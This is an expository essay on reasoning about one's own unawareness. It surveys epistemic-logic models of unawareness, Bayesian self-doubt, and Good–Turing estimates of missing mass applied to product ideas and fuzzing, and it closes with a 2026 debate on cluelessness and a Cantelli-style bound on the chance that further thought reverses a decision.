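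Direct evidence about current theories is hard to get, because nobody can yet say which of them have rivals that no one has thought of. Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived Alternatives and the Cathedral Problem*, suggests that such evidence might eventually come from theories staying stable for a long time despite vigorous attempts to replace them, while funders supported unpopular approaches and different fields agreed with one another. Stability alone wouldn't be enough, since a theory also survives when nobody tries to replace it. This evidence might take generations to accumulate, so the scientists who rely on a theory may not live to see it, like masons who die before their cathedral is finished.

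Ruhmkorff adds that it is unclear which fields Stanford's doubts apply to. If people are bad at judging when they have run out of alternatives, they can't simply pick out the fields where scientists have done so. Ruhmkorff tentatively concludes that either optimism or pessimism is permissible for scientists, partly because some would work less well if they had to regard their theories as probably false. That may be a good reason to encourage optimism, but like the walker's reason to jump, it has no bearing on whether the optimistic belief is true.

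Muntean proposes a way to reduce the number of unconceived alternatives without conceiving of them. If scientists expect two theories to fit into a single account, they can rule out any alternative to one of them that conflicts with the evidence for the other. Kershner's proof about seven-sided tiles likewise ruled out shapes that nobody had drawn, but it follows from geometry, while scientists have to judge which theories should fit together and which evidence to trust. Kelvin, for example, insisted that physics and geology must agree and concluded that the geologists should change their figures.

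## What an agent can know about gaps in its own awareness

Historians can say what Kelvin overlooked because they know about nuclear fusion, but Kelvin could only examine his own thoughts. Logicians and economists have built formal models of agents who reason about their own knowledge, which show how much an agent could learn about gaps in its awareness by reflection alone. In the simplest models an agent can't have gaps, and in some others it has gaps but is certain that it has none.

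### Not knowing that one does not know

Logicians write K*p* for "the agent knows that *p*" and ¬ for "not". Let *p* be "the fuel pump has failed". The mechanic doesn't know this (¬K*p*), and she knows that she doesn't know it (K¬K*p*). The mechanic who retired in 1960 doesn't know that the key lacks the right chip, but he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because the question has never crossed his mind. In 1994 the economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini turned this difference into a definition. An agent is aware of *p* if

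K*p* or K¬K*p*.

Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, a survey of these models, points out that the definition becomes trivial if one adds *negative introspection*, the rule that an agent who doesn't know something always knows that she doesn't. The argument takes two lines:

- If K*p*, the agent is aware of *p* by the first half of the definition.
- If ¬K*p*, negative introspection gives K¬K*p*, so she is aware of *p* by the second half.

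Suppose an agent is aware of a statement if it either knows the statement is true or knows that it doesn't know this. Negative introspection is the assumption that an agent who doesn't know something knows that it doesn't know it. Under this assumption, one of the two conditions always holds, so the agent is aware of everything. Most economic models had implicitly assumed negative introspection, because economists wanted agents who make no mistakes in processing information, and so had ruled out agents who had failed to consider something.

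Giving up negative introspection doesn't solve the problem. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Rustichini proved that unawareness can't occur in a standard model, which represents an event as the set of states in which it happens. They needed only four assumptions, here in Schipper's version:

- **Plausibility.** Someone unaware of an event doesn't know it, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
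- **KU introspection.** Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of a particular event.
- **AU reflection.** Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- **Necessitation.** Everyone knows the trivial event, the one that happens in every state.

Suppose the retired mechanic is unaware of the chip, and call this fact *U*. By AU reflection he is unaware of *U*, so by plausibility he doesn't know that he doesn't know *U*. But by KU introspection nobody ever knows *U*, so "he doesn't know *U*" is true in every state. By necessitation he knows whatever is true in every state, so he knows that he doesn't know *U*. This contradicts what followed from plausibility, so he can't have been unaware of the chip.

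### What later models give up

The proof treats "he doesn't know that he is unaware of the chip" as the same event as "it is raining or it isn't", because both are true in every state. This relies on an assumption Dekel and colleagues called *event sufficiency*, which means that if two sentences are true in the same states, an agent who knows one knows the other, and an agent unaware of one is unaware of the other.

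Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already built a model without this assumption in 1988. They give each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of, and the agent knows a sentence only if it is on the list and true in every state he considers possible. The retired mechanic can then know that it is either raining or not without knowing anything about chips.

Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Schipper instead dropped the assumption that every question has an answer in every state. Their 2006 model has several sets of states, some described in a richer vocabulary than others. The retired mechanic considers only states described in terms of batteries, spark and fuel, and in those states the statement that the key has the right chip is neither true nor false. A statement about chips is therefore never true in every state of the model, so he can know the trivial event without knowing that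 statement.

Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, also uses states that leave some questions open, but keeps the ordinary logic of events and weakens plausibility instead. In the paper's example, Sherlock Holmes's assistant Watson will notice a dog if it barks but won't think about barking if it doesn't. When the dog is silent, Watson is unaware of the barking and unaware of that unawareness. He could never know that he was unaware of it, so "Watson doesn't know that he is unaware of the barking" is always true, which makes it the trivial event, and Watson knows the trivial event. Holliday accepts this conclusion. Watson knows something that a logician could describe in terms of barking, but he doesn't think of it that way, just as a pupil can know the number 7 without having heard of an enormous number that could be used to calculate it. Holliday therefore avoids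 the contradiction by requiring the second half of plausibility only when "she doesn't know the event" is not itself trivial.

Holliday also rejects Modica and Rustichini's definition. In the counterexample, an investor believes he knows that a firm is profitable, but the firm is losing money and hiding it by fraud. He doesn't know that the firm is profitable, since it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, since he thinks he does. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is thinking about it. He is actually unaware of a sophisticated type of fraud. If someone described it to him, he might see that none of his checks had ruled it out. His overconfidence about the firm's profitability comes from his unawareness of this type of fraud, so examining whether the firm is profitable may not reveal the gap.

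### A trade between two people with different gaps

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper give an example of how such gaps can affect dealings between people. An owner is considering selling a firm whose shares are worth $100 each. She knows that a lawsuit might lower each share's value by $20 but hasn't thought of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. A buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. The two events are independent, and each has a probability of one half.

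The owner, who is aware of the lawsuit but not the innovation, values a share at $90, while the buyer, who is aware only of the innovation, values it at $110. Both are therefore eager to trade at $100, although someone aware of both events would value a share at $100 and expect neither side to gain. The owner knows that the buyer has overlooked the lawsuit, and she can't suppose that he is thinking about an innovation she hasn't considered herself. She therefore assumes that he values a share at exactly $100 and doesn't mind whether he buys. The buyer likewise assumes that she values it at $100 and doesn't mind whether she sells. Each knows that the other has overlooked something, but neither suspects that they have done so themselves.

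Schipper explains that even a tiny cost upsets this arrangement. If the buyer has to pay a tax of $1 per share, the buyer the owner imagines would not buy, because he would pay $101 for something he values at $100. An offer from the real buyer would then not fit her picture of him. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proved more generally that agents whose beliefs derive from the same initial probabilities can't all be certain that both sides strictly want to trade, certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on. A puzzling offer gives the owner a reason to suspect a gap in her awareness that she could not have found by thinking about the firm, though it might only mean that the buyer is foolish.

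### An agent that assumes it has missed nothing

Gossner and Tsakas (2009), in *A reasoning approach to knowledge, introspection and unawareness*, study an agent who takes for granted that his awareness is complete. They start with *primitive propositions*, which are facts about the world that don't mention the agent's knowledge, such as "it is raining". They call the agent *conscious* of a proposition if he either knows it and is aware that he does, or doesn't know it and realizes that he doesn't. The agent knows every logical truth and draws every consequence of what he knows. He also assumes that he is conscious of every primitive proposition, and treats this assumption as if it were a truth of logic.

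Two people are each about to buy a house. One has thought of termites and knows that she doesn't know whether the house has any. The other has never thought of termites. Both assume that they either know each basic fact about the house or know that they don't know it.

By Theorem 1, a buyer who correctly assumes that she is conscious of every primitive proposition is conscious of all propositions, including complicated ones about her own knowledge. Logicians usually postulate this kind of self-knowledge, but here it follows from simpler assumptions. Gossner and Tsakas first prove that anyone who makes the buyer's assumption must, by her own reasoning, also assume that she is conscious of everything built from the primitive propositions. This second assumption is true whenever the first one is, because it follows from it.

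Now suppose the agent assumes that he is conscious of everything, but he is not conscious of some primitive proposition *p*. He can still form long chains such as "I know that I don't know that I know *p*". Because of his assumption, he treats every chain with an even number of "don't"s as equivalent to "I know *p*", and every chain with an odd number as equivalent to "I don't know *p*". So he either thinks he knows *p*, thinks he doesn't, or has no view about it at any level.

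| | He knows *p* | He does not know *p* |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks he knows *p* | Correct | Delusion: a traveller is sure of the way and then gets lost |
| He thinks he doesn't know *p* | Delusion: a child can ride a bicycle but hasn't realized it | Correct |
| He has no view | Unaware of his own knowledge | Unaware of *p*: a buyer has never thought of termites |

If the agent also assumes that whatever he knows is true, he can't make the traveller's mistake. Then, whenever he doesn't know a basic fact and doesn't realize that he doesn't know it, he is unaware of it in a strong sense, meaning that he doesn't know it, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, doesn't know *that*, and so on indefinitely.

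Both buyers assume they have considered everything, and both reason flawlessly from that assumption. They differ only in whether it is true. Either could argue, "I assume I have considered everything, and I reason perfectly, so I have considered everything," and the one who overlooked termites would be wrong. More reasoning power would not help him, because he already draws every consequence of what he believes.

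The model fits an oversight better than a missing concept. Because the agent knows every logical truth, the buyer who has never thought of termites still counts as knowing that the house either has termites or doesn't. He also counts as believing that he either knows about the termites or knows that he doesn't know about them. Someone without the concept of a termite could believe neither. If a friend asked the buyer whether he knew about termites, he would realize at once that he had no answer, but he couldn't ask himself without first thinking of the question.

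### Arguing from past surprises and other people's gaps

The buyers' belief that their awareness was complete was an assumption, but Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, prove that a player in a standard model of games can't avoid this belief. They represent limited awareness by deleting branches from the tree of ways the game could go. A player believes whatever is true in every line of play that remains on her tree and fits what she has seen. To assess the claim "there is a proposition I am unaware of", she has to go through the propositions she can express. She is aware of all of them, so she concludes that the claim is false, however many branches are missing.

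Grant and Quiggin don't think people should trust this conclusion. They argue that deduction within the player's own model is the wrong method and that she should also use induction, in two ways.

One way for an agent to learn about gaps in her awareness is to look at her own past. If her awareness has grown, she can remember a time when she was unaware of something, as the mechanic remembers the years before she had heard of keys with chips in them. Under Grant and Quiggin's definition, a claim has historical support if the player believes that it was once true and doesn't believe that it was ever false. They prove that a player whose awareness has grown has historical support for the claim that she is still unaware of something. Stanford similarly argues from the oversights of past scientists to those of present ones. But a claim either has historical support or doesn't, so the mechanic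 can't use the definition to work out how likely she is to be surprised again.

A player can also infer gaps in her own awareness from gaps in other people's. If she believes that everyone else is unaware of something, induction suggests that she is unaware of something too. In the trade example, the owner can see that the buyer has overlooked the lawsuit, so she should wonder what she has overlooked. But the comparison might instead make her more confident in her own awareness. In the model, a player can't credit others with awareness of anything she hasn't considered, so everyone else seems to be at most as aware as she is. Grant and Quiggin allow that a player who is better at a particular kind of problem may conclude that she has considered everything relevant even though her opponent hasn't. But she would need more evidence than being better than her opponent, because a person can notice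 more than everyone around her and still miss something.

They propose practical rules of thumb. One rule forbids a trade if induction supports the claim that the other side knows of something that would make the trade a losing one. If either the owner or the buyer follows this rule, the sale doesn't take place.

Under another rule, the *Small World Principle*, a player may treat herself as aware of everything relevant if the rest of the game is simple enough. For example, she might reason that she has always noticed unforeseen dangers at least three moves before they arrived, so with only three moves left she has probably missed nothing.

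The player has to judge simplicity from the game as she sees it. Grant and Quiggin require that any measure of complexity never fall as awareness grows, so a game with missing branches always looks at least as simple as the full game. Overlooking more therefore makes it easier for a player to meet the condition for believing that she has overlooked nothing. The principle is most likely to mislead a player with large gaps in her awareness. Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that it can't guarantee against surprises.

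### Knowing that something is missing without being able to name it

A family doctor who sends a patient to a cancer specialist knows that the specialist is aware of things that could help and that she herself has never thought of. She can't say what they are, because if she could, she would be aware of them. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, developed a logic that can express her state of mind. It depends on the order of two phrases:

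- The doctor knows that there is something she is unaware of.
- There is something that the doctor knows she is unaware of.

The first sentence can be true while the second is false, just as a detective can know that someone committed a murder without knowing who did. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of an investor and a broker who both know that the stock market is more likely to rise than fall tomorrow. Only the broker has thought about Amazon's upcoming announcement of higher earnings. The investor knows that the broker is aware of something that he isn't, but doesn't know that it concerns Amazon.

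A defect of this logic was that an agent had to be certain either that he was aware of everything or that he wasn't. Every state in the model contained the same things to be aware of, and the agent was aware of the same things in every state he considered possible. So if he was unaware of something in one of those states, he was unaware of it in all of them.

Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, solved this by letting different states have different vocabularies. The doctor may consider two states possible. One contains only the diseases she has thought of, and the other contains an additional one, which the model labels *q*. She is aware of the same diseases in both, but her list is complete only in the first, so she is unsure whether it is complete. She learns nothing about the disease from the label. If *q* is missing from the actual state,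 replacing it with another label missing from that state doesn't change what she knows or believes there.

An agent can still know a lot about an unnamed item. The doctor can know that the specialist has thought of it, that the specialist knows it is true, or that there are at least two such items, one of which only a third colleague has heard of. Such knowledge makes an unnamed item more useful than the "or something else" at the end of the mechanic's list. The mechanic can't order a spare part for an unnamed fault, but if she knows that the manufacturer's technicians are aware of one, she can call them.

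Walker (2011), in *Unawareness with 'possible' possible worlds*, objects to letting the vocabulary vary between states. If a card game has ten rules, a model of this kind could include a state in which the game has an eleventh rule and a player is fully aware only if she knows all eleven. By the standard that applies to the actual state, that state is not possible. Economists would also struggle to say what a player would win or lose in it. Walker therefore uses a single standard of full awareness and separately models the agent's *conjecture* about whether she is fully aware. The conjecture can be true or false whether or not she is fully aware.

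Two examples show why Walker wants this freedom. Martha, an inexperienced gambler, correctly works out that nobody can beat her hand, but she declines to bet because there may be rules she hasn't heard of. In fact there are none. Eunice, an experienced social worker, interviews a family she has long known. She is confident that she is aware of every relevant concern, finds that none of them applies, and reports that there is nothing to worry about. She is wrong, because she has missed a relevant concern. Walker regards both women as reasonable.

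Walker doesn't model where a conjecture comes from, but suggests induction of the kind Grant and Quiggin describe. Such induction might go wrong in Eunice's case. Her years of experience could justify her conjecture only if she had found out afterwards when her earlier assessments had missed something, and a social worker may never hear about those families.

### Bayesian agents who are certain to find the truth

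The agents discussed so far were unaware of some possibilities. Gordon Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) describes an agent who is aware of them all but still isn't allowed to doubt herself. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) She sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether the whole sequence has a certain property, such as eventually repeating the same pattern forever. She gives this hypothesis an initial probability and updates it by Bayes' theorem. According to a standard result, she must be certain from the start that her probability will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false.

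Belot argues that this certainty is unjustified. Suppose the agent is open-minded, meaning that whatever digits she has seen, some further run of digits would make her think the hypothesis probably true, and another would make her think it probably false. An adversary who inserted a block of digits from time to time could then keep her changing her mind forever, whatever digits came in between. Mathematicians call a set of sequences topologically large when an adversary can force the sequence into the set in this way. The sequences on which she never settles on the truth form such a set, yet she must give that set probability zero.

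However, a topologically small set can have probability 1. For example, the set of sequences in which the share of 1s converges to one half is topologically small, but a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. So Belot's result doesn't mean that the agent should expect to fail, though it does make it harder to see why even a slight doubt would be irrational.

Adam Elga replies in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the result depends on *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians reject this rule and can therefore allow an agent to doubt that she will reach the truth. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the digits come from fair coin tosses forever or that at some point a machine takes over and prints only 0s, but she gives each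 particular takeover time a probability of zero. After any finite number of digits, she is certain that the machine hasn't yet taken over, so the probability that it ever will remains at one half. She knows in advance that she will never find out. But it seems stubborn rather than humble to keep the probability at one half even after a million 0s in a row.

Brian Weatherson's *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (2015) accepts Belot's argument against agents with exact probabilities and recommends inexact probabilities instead. On this view, a person's opinions correspond to a set of probability functions. Each function gives probability 1 to its own success but needn't do so for the others. The person can therefore be less than certain that her opinions will converge on the truth.

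Both replies let the agent doubt herself, but neither specifies how much she should. In Belot's case, she was certain of success because she used her own initial probabilities to judge how well those probabilities would serve her. Someone with very different initial probabilities would be equally certain of his success.

### Testing a capacity without relying on it

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid remarked that it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. William Alston later used the term *epistemic circularity* for relying on a faculty to establish that the same faculty is reliable. A mechanic does this if she tests her ability to think of causes of a fault by trying to think of causes she has missed. She will probably find none whether her ability is excellent or poor, so the result is almost no evidence of which it is.

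Testing a capacity by using it can still be worthwhile if an inadequate capacity would probably fail the test. A bookkeeper who adds a column down and then up is using arithmetic to check her arithmetic, but if she adds carelessly, the two totals will often differ. Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it, because a bookkeeper who consistently makes the same mistake would get the same wrong total twice.

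Grant and Quiggin face the same difficulty with their rules of thumb. Whether a rule works well for a player depends on the full game, including the branches she has overlooked, so she can't work it out from her own version of the game, though an outside observer who sees the full game can. She may be able to judge the rule later, when she is aware of more, and she can also look at how well it has worked in similar situations. Each of these judgements uses information that her present awareness doesn't supply.

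The mechanic can also test herself on past cases. She takes the garage's records of old breakdowns, covers up the diagnoses, lists possible causes for each car, and checks whether the recorded cause is on her list. The test works even if she is bad at thinking of causes, because recognizing that a cause is missing from a list is much easier than thinking of it. Even the mechanic who retired in 1960 could read "faulty chip in key" and see that it wasn't on his list.

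She still depends on other people, because the records contain only the causes that somebody eventually identified. A fault that nobody at the garage has ever recognized can't lower her score. She also depends on her own judgement to decide whether today's car is similar enough to the old ones for the score to apply. A new model may differ from them in an important way that she hasn't considered.

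## Estimating what is missing from the rate of new discoveries

The mechanic can test herself on old breakdowns only because somebody wrote down the right diagnosis. Statisticians can estimate how much a list leaves out even when nobody knows the right answers, by looking at how often the same items recur.

### Items that came up only once

Suppose a chain of garages asks 200 mechanics to name one cause of a car that won't start. Dozens say "flat battery", and most other causes also come up several times, but eight come up only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size, giving 8/200, or 4 percent. This estimates the *missing mass*, the total probability of all kinds not yet seen. If the garages ask one more mechanic, the chance of hearing a new cause is about 4 percent.

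We can see why this works by setting one answer aside and checking whether it appears among the other 199. It counts as new only if nobody else gave it. If we repeat this for every answer, 8 of the 200 count as new. The chance of a new answer after 199 is therefore about 4 percent, and one more answer hardly changes it.

Alan Turing developed the estimate while breaking German codes in the Second World War. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000) explains that the key for the German navy's Enigma machine included a three-letter sequence, which an operator chose from a book. The book listed the sequences in random order, but operators tended to open it at the same places, such as where the binding had creased, and so reused entries. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had been used before. I. J. Good, who worked with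 him, published the method in 1953.

On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/*m*, where *m* is the sample size. For 200 answers that is half a percentage point. But any one sample can be much further off, so McAllester and Schapire also prove an error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is no more than

*G* + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/δ)/*m*),

where *G* is the Good–Turing estimate. For 200 answers and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the second term is about 0.65. The garages can therefore rule out only a missing mass above 69 percent. They would need about 34,000 answers to bring the margin down to five percentage points.

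The bound is wide partly because it must hold for every possible distribution of answers and partly because the proof is loose. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a sharper result from later work, which lowers the limit from 69 to about 37 percent when combined with a step of McAllester and Schapire's proof. Typical errors are smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case mean squared error for the estimate of between 0.608/*m* and 0.617/*m*, so the typical error for 200 answers is at most about 5.5 percentage points. That is still larger than the estimate itself, which is 4 percent.

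A small missing mass is especially hard to measure in proportion to its size. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no method can get the ratio of the estimate to the true value right for every distribution, however large the sample. If each cause in the sample had been named by at least two mechanics, the estimate would be zero, even though a cause that one mechanic in 500 would name has a 67 percent chance of being missed in 200 answers.

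The 4 percent is also not the probability that the list is incomplete, and it doesn't measure how many causes are missing. Eight missing causes that each make up 0.5 percent of answers would give the same missing mass as 400 that each make up 0.01 percent.

The mechanic can't apply the method to her own list of five causes. The method needs independent draws that can repeat, and a person making a list doesn't write "flat battery" twice. Each cause appears once, so the estimate of what is missing would be 5/5, or 100 percent. To use the method, she would have to ask many colleagues separately.

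### Product ideas

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, collected 1,368 ideas in this way. Students in five courses worked separately, usually proposing five ideas each for new products, services or businesses, such as a dating service that would seat single people together on planes. Other students then sorted overlapping batches of about 80 ideas and marked those that were essentially identical. Two ideas counted as the same under the strict standard if at least 70 percent of the raters who saw both had marked them as identical, and under the loose standard if at least 50 percent had.

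The share of ideas that matched no other idea in the set is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next idea would be new:

| Set | Ideas | No match (strict) | No match (loose) | Estimated total of different ideas (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 232 | 89% | 60% | 2,165 (1,205–3,704) |
| Web-based products | 249 | 90% | 70% | 2,735 (1,493–4,762) |
| New products, 2008 | 290 | 85% | 68% | 2,115 (1,333–3,333) |
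| New products, 2009 | 286 | 85% | 58% | 2,056 (1,299–3,226) |
| Classroom technologies | 311 | 68% | 25% | 1,103 (806–1,493) |

Kornish and Ulrich calculated the totals in the last column with a method that ecologists use to count fish. An ecologist catches fish one at a time and puts each one back. The more often the same fish turn up, the smaller the lake's population must be. If there are *T* equally likely ideas, then *N* proposals should contain about *T*(1 − e^(−*N*/*T*)) different ones. The 290 product ideas from 2008 included 271 different ones, so *T* is about 2,115. Under this model, the next idea has an 87 percent chance of being new, close to the Good–Turing figure of 85 percent. Allowing some ideas to be more popular than others raised the estimated totals only slightly.

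So 58 students working on the same assignment probably found little more than a tenth of the ideas that people like them could have produced. No student could have learned this from their own five ideas.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same idea. For classroom technologies, changing from the strict to the loose standard lowers the chance of a new idea from 68 to 25 percent. When Kornish and Ulrich grouped the 2008 product ideas more broadly, the ideas covered 147 of an estimated 225 needs, such as carrying particular items while travelling, and 88 of an estimated 103 general categories, such as travel. A list can therefore cover nearly all the categories while missing most of the specific ideas.

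Similarity between ideas is also messy, because one idea may resemble a second, and the second a third, without the first resembling the third. Under the loose standard, a combined backpack and umbrella ended up in the same connected group as a hands-free coffee sleeve. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies a related quantity, the chance that a new item will resemble something seen exactly a given number of times, such as once. Yi proves that overlapping resemblances don't make the worst-case error grow faster than it does for exact matches. But the proof requires choosing the standard of resemblance in advance, so it doesn't cover someone who loosens the standard after seeing how many ideas went unmatched.

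### Paths through a computer program

Software testers have a similar problem when a *fuzzer*, a tool that generates random inputs, runs a program on millions of them and it never crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each path through the program as a species and each input as an animal an ecologist has caught. The Good–Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input will follow a path no earlier input took. If the tester's tools detect every crash, this is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of crash.

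Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image-reading library. After 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had come up only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had come up only once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

A tester who watched only the time since the last discovery would have got the opposite impression. At the 12-hour mark, AFL had found nothing new for almost 18 minutes, while at the 24-hour mark it had found a new path just 31 seconds earlier. In this run, the time since the last discovery could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. The mechanic relies on the same kind of signal when she stops because nothing has come to mind for a while.

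Böhme also estimated the total number of paths, using a formula from ecology that adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already found. *f*₁ is the number of paths seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. The formula gives about 6,400 paths at 12 hours and 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392, and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was probably about 1,000 too high, and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low. It implied that AFL had found 98 percent of the paths by then, when the true figure was less than 95 percent.

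A fuzzer builds new inputs from old ones that reached new parts of the program, so its inputs aren't independent and its discoveries can come in bursts. After ten minutes, AFL had run 70.5 percent of the program's statements. Böhme's formulas predicted 71.7 percent after fifteen minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent. People build on their discoveries too, so a period with few new ideas may end when one leads to many others. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking such formulas on artificial programs whose reachable parts are known, since nobody can work these out in general for real programs.

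### Items out of reach and items that matter

These estimates cover only what the same source could produce. Böhme notes that all the statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. Kornish and Ulrich estimate how many ideas an unlimited number of "comparable idea generators" would produce, and remark that schoolchildren would suggest different surgical instruments than surgeons would. If the garages had asked 200 mechanics in 1960, the mechanics' answers might have overlapped so much that every cause they named came up at least twice. The estimate would then have been zero, even though none of the mechanics could have named a faulty chip in the key.

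The Good–Turing estimate also weights items by how often people name them, regardless of how much they matter. A cause that only one mechanic in 1,000 would mention contributes a tenth of a percent to the missing mass, even if overlooking it could start a fire. In software testing, a 0.8-in-a-million chance of a new path is the chance that AFL's next input will reach one. An attacker chooses inputs differently and may be looking for the ones that AFL almost never generates.

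Kornish and Ulrich found some evidence that rare ideas aren't especially important. Other students tended to rate ideas higher when they resembled many others, perhaps because those ideas met widespread needs. But these ratings measured how promising a product seemed, and a diagnosis can be wrong because it left out a cause that hardly anyone would have suggested.

Counting only the items that matter is a partial remedy. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) adapts the estimate to any chosen set of interesting items by dividing the number of those items seen exactly once by the sample size. If one of the garages' eight unusual answers was a dangerous fault, the chance that the next answer will be a new dangerous fault is about 1/200. If none of the eight was dangerous, the estimate is zero, which means little in a sample of 200. The method also depends on people recognizing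 that an item is dangerous when somebody names it.

### Past reversals as evidence of more to come

A debate about altruism has raised the question of how to estimate what is missing when one overlooked consideration could reverse a decision. Anthony DiGiovanni has argued since 2025 that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in time or space, can't tell which actions achieve this. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues partly from history that such people are probably unaware of some important considerations, because they have repeatedly discovered ones that made a seemingly good action look bad. DiGiovanni concludes that they should suspend judgement about which actions are best overall.

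The argument from past reversals resembles Stanford's argument from the theories that past scientists overlooked, and it raises similar questions about the sample. Three reversals among ten considerations would be a much stronger warning than three among a thousand. DiGiovanni notes that people may be more likely to think of hypotheses they find interesting, so the ones they know about aren't a fair sample of the rest. This also weakens the argument from past reversals, because people may remember a reversal, which makes a good story, better than the many considerations that changed little.

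In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in July 2026, Ben West asked DiGiovanni for the clearest example of a reversal. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns that persuade people to eat less beef. Some people switch to chicken or other small animals, which provide much less food for each day an animal spends on a factory farm. The campaigns may therefore increase the total time animals spend suffering. DiGiovanni guessed that many people thought such campaigns were clearly good before they heard this argument and clearly bad afterwards.

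West replied that people in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, had known about the problem for years. West recalled probably coming across it in a 2007 post, and might have misjudged its importance, but didn't consider that the same as being unaware of it. West also said that new considerations had become rarer. People in the movement used to talk a lot about undiscovered "crucial considerations", but their discussions in 2026 mostly seemed to be more precise versions of those in 2016. This is an informal version of the Good–Turing argument. West acknowledged that the movement might just be bad at this research, or that the next big surprise might not have come yet.

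DiGiovanni answered that people could know about a risk in general terms and still give it too little weight because they hadn't seen specifically how it could happen. On this view, West's examples still count as evidence of more surprises to come. Kornish and Ulrich's results suggest how both could be right about the record, since the students had found most of the product categories but few of the specific ideas. The important question is whether a new category or a new detail within a familiar one is more likely to change a decision.

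Another participant thought the movement was too young for anyone to infer much about the distant future from its record, and suggested looking back a thousand years. Chinese alchemists looking for a way to live forever discovered gunpowder, and they could hardly have foreseen guns. In the beef campaign, by contrast, anyone who knew a few facts about diets and farming could have worked out the problem by reasoning alone.

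### West's bound

Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats cases like the beef campaign as typical. People may know the facts about diets and farms but not have put them together, so they learn no new fact when someone explains the problem. West therefore regards unawareness as unfinished computation, or logical non-omniscience, and argues that people can put a limit on the chance that further thought will reverse their decision. West wrote the essay for a competition that invited criticism of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition drew 76 entries and that the judges, who included DiGiovanni, gave the top prizes to other lines of reply.

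Suppose a person is comparing actions A and B. Let *v* be her current estimate of how much better A is than B, and let *V*\* be the estimate she would settle on if she could think forever. If *v* is positive and *V*\* is negative, she prefers A now but would eventually prefer B.

West assumes that her successive estimates form a *martingale*, which means that at each stage her expectation of the next estimate equals the present one. She may expect her estimate to change, but she doesn't expect it to rise or fall on average. Her current expectation of *V*\* is therefore *v*.

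Let *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on be the changes still to come, and let *R* be the expected sum of their squares. *V*\* − *v* is the sum of these changes, so squaring it gives their squares plus products such as *d*₁*d*₂. Each product averages zero because the expected value of *d*₂ is zero whatever *d*₁ turns out to be. The variance of *V*\*, which is its expected squared distance from *v*, is therefore *R*.

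The rest is a standard result called Cantelli's inequality. For the decision to reverse, *V*\* must end up at least *v* below its average. Whenever that happens, and for any positive number *t*, the square of (*V*\* − *v* − *t*) is at least (*v* + *t*)². The average of that square is *R* + *t*², so the probability of a reversal can't exceed (*R* + *t*²)/(*v* + *t*)². This ceiling is lowest when *t* = *R*/*v*, which gives

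P(reversal) ≤ 1/(1 + *v*²/*R*).

The probability of a reversal is at most 1/5 when *v* = 2 and *R* = 1, and at most 1/101 when *v* = 10 and *R* = 1. This bound depends only on the ratio of *v* to the square root of *R*, so the units don't matter. A garage owner who thinks repairing a car will earn $200 more than scrapping it, and who expects further thought to change this figure by about $100, gets the same bound of 1/5.

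The bound holds for any distribution with that average and variance, and it can't be improved without knowing more about the distribution. Suppose *V*\* is 2.5 with probability 4/5 and 0 with probability 1/5. Its average is 2, its variance is 1, and its chance of being zero is exactly the 1/5 that the bound allows. If *V*\* followed a bell curve with the same average and variance, its chance of falling below zero would be only about 2 percent.

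### Whether the estimates form a martingale

West justifies the martingale assumption by arguing that a person who can foresee that more thinking will lower her estimate should lower it now. Otherwise a bookmaker who knew how she would change her mind could make money by trading bets with her before and after she did. West compares this to *logical inductors*, computer programs that assign probabilities to statements they haven't yet proved or refuted. No reasonably fast program can carry out a trading strategy that makes unlimited profits against them while risking only a limited loss.

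This makes the assumption a standard for rational people, but actual people's estimates may still drift in one direction. Someone who proposes a project often thinks of its benefits first and its drawbacks later. Unless she notices this pattern and allows for it, she will apply the formula to an estimate that is too high. Suppose *v* is 2 and *R* is 1, but the drawbacks she has yet to consider will lower the estimate by 1 on average. Her real margin is then 1, and the bound is 1/2 instead of 1/5.

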